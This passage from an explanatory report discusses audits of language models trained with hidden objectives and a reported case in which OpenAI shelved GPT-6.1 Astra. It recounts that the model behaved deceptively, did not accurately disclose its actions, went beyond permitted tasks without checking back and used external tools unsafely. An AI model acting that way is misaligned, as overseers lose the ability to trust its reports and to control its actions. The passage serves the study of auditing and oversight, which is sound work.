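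Neither AuditBench nor the exercise by Marks and colleagues compares hidden objectives across model sizes. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, which showed the behaviors and rarely confessed, but the reported audits cover only the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Auditing the smaller models would be a useful start, although Qwen and Llama differ in much more than size. A better experiment would train several sizes of one model family on the same objectives until they all pursued them equally often, with a matched control at each size. Researchers could then compare clean performance, deliberation and how often auditors succeed.

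Such an experiment would still start with planted objectives. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, so their models may be easier to audit than a model whose unwanted goals arose more diffusely during training.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more capable but less trustworthy. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behavior in the model than in its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do, without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model sometimes used external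 tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

Nobody has reported planting these behaviors, so the case is closer than any model organism to the concern about unintended goals. It counts against a broad claim that misbehavior in more capable models has no visible downside. The problems appeared in tests before release, and because of them OpenAI lost a product it had planned to launch in October.

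The case better supports the narrower claim about clean performance. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing a task, so a buyer who looked only at such results would have preferred it. OpenAI found the problem because it also tested whether the model stayed within its permissions and reported its actions truthfully.

It is doubtful that the model had a divergent objective. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model push through obstacles and keeping it within its authorized scope. A model that has learned to finish tasks by almost any means could overstep its permissions and misreport its work without any goal of its own. The news reports give neither the sizes of the two models nor their test scores,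 so the case is not evidence about the effect of size. There is also a selection effect, because a model that had hidden its misbehavior successfully would have passed the tests and gone unreported.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 2026. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects and reports that OpenAI had held back the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. The company had also resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, this time without internet access. This restriction limits what a model can do during training, whether or not anyone has found a hidden goal in it.
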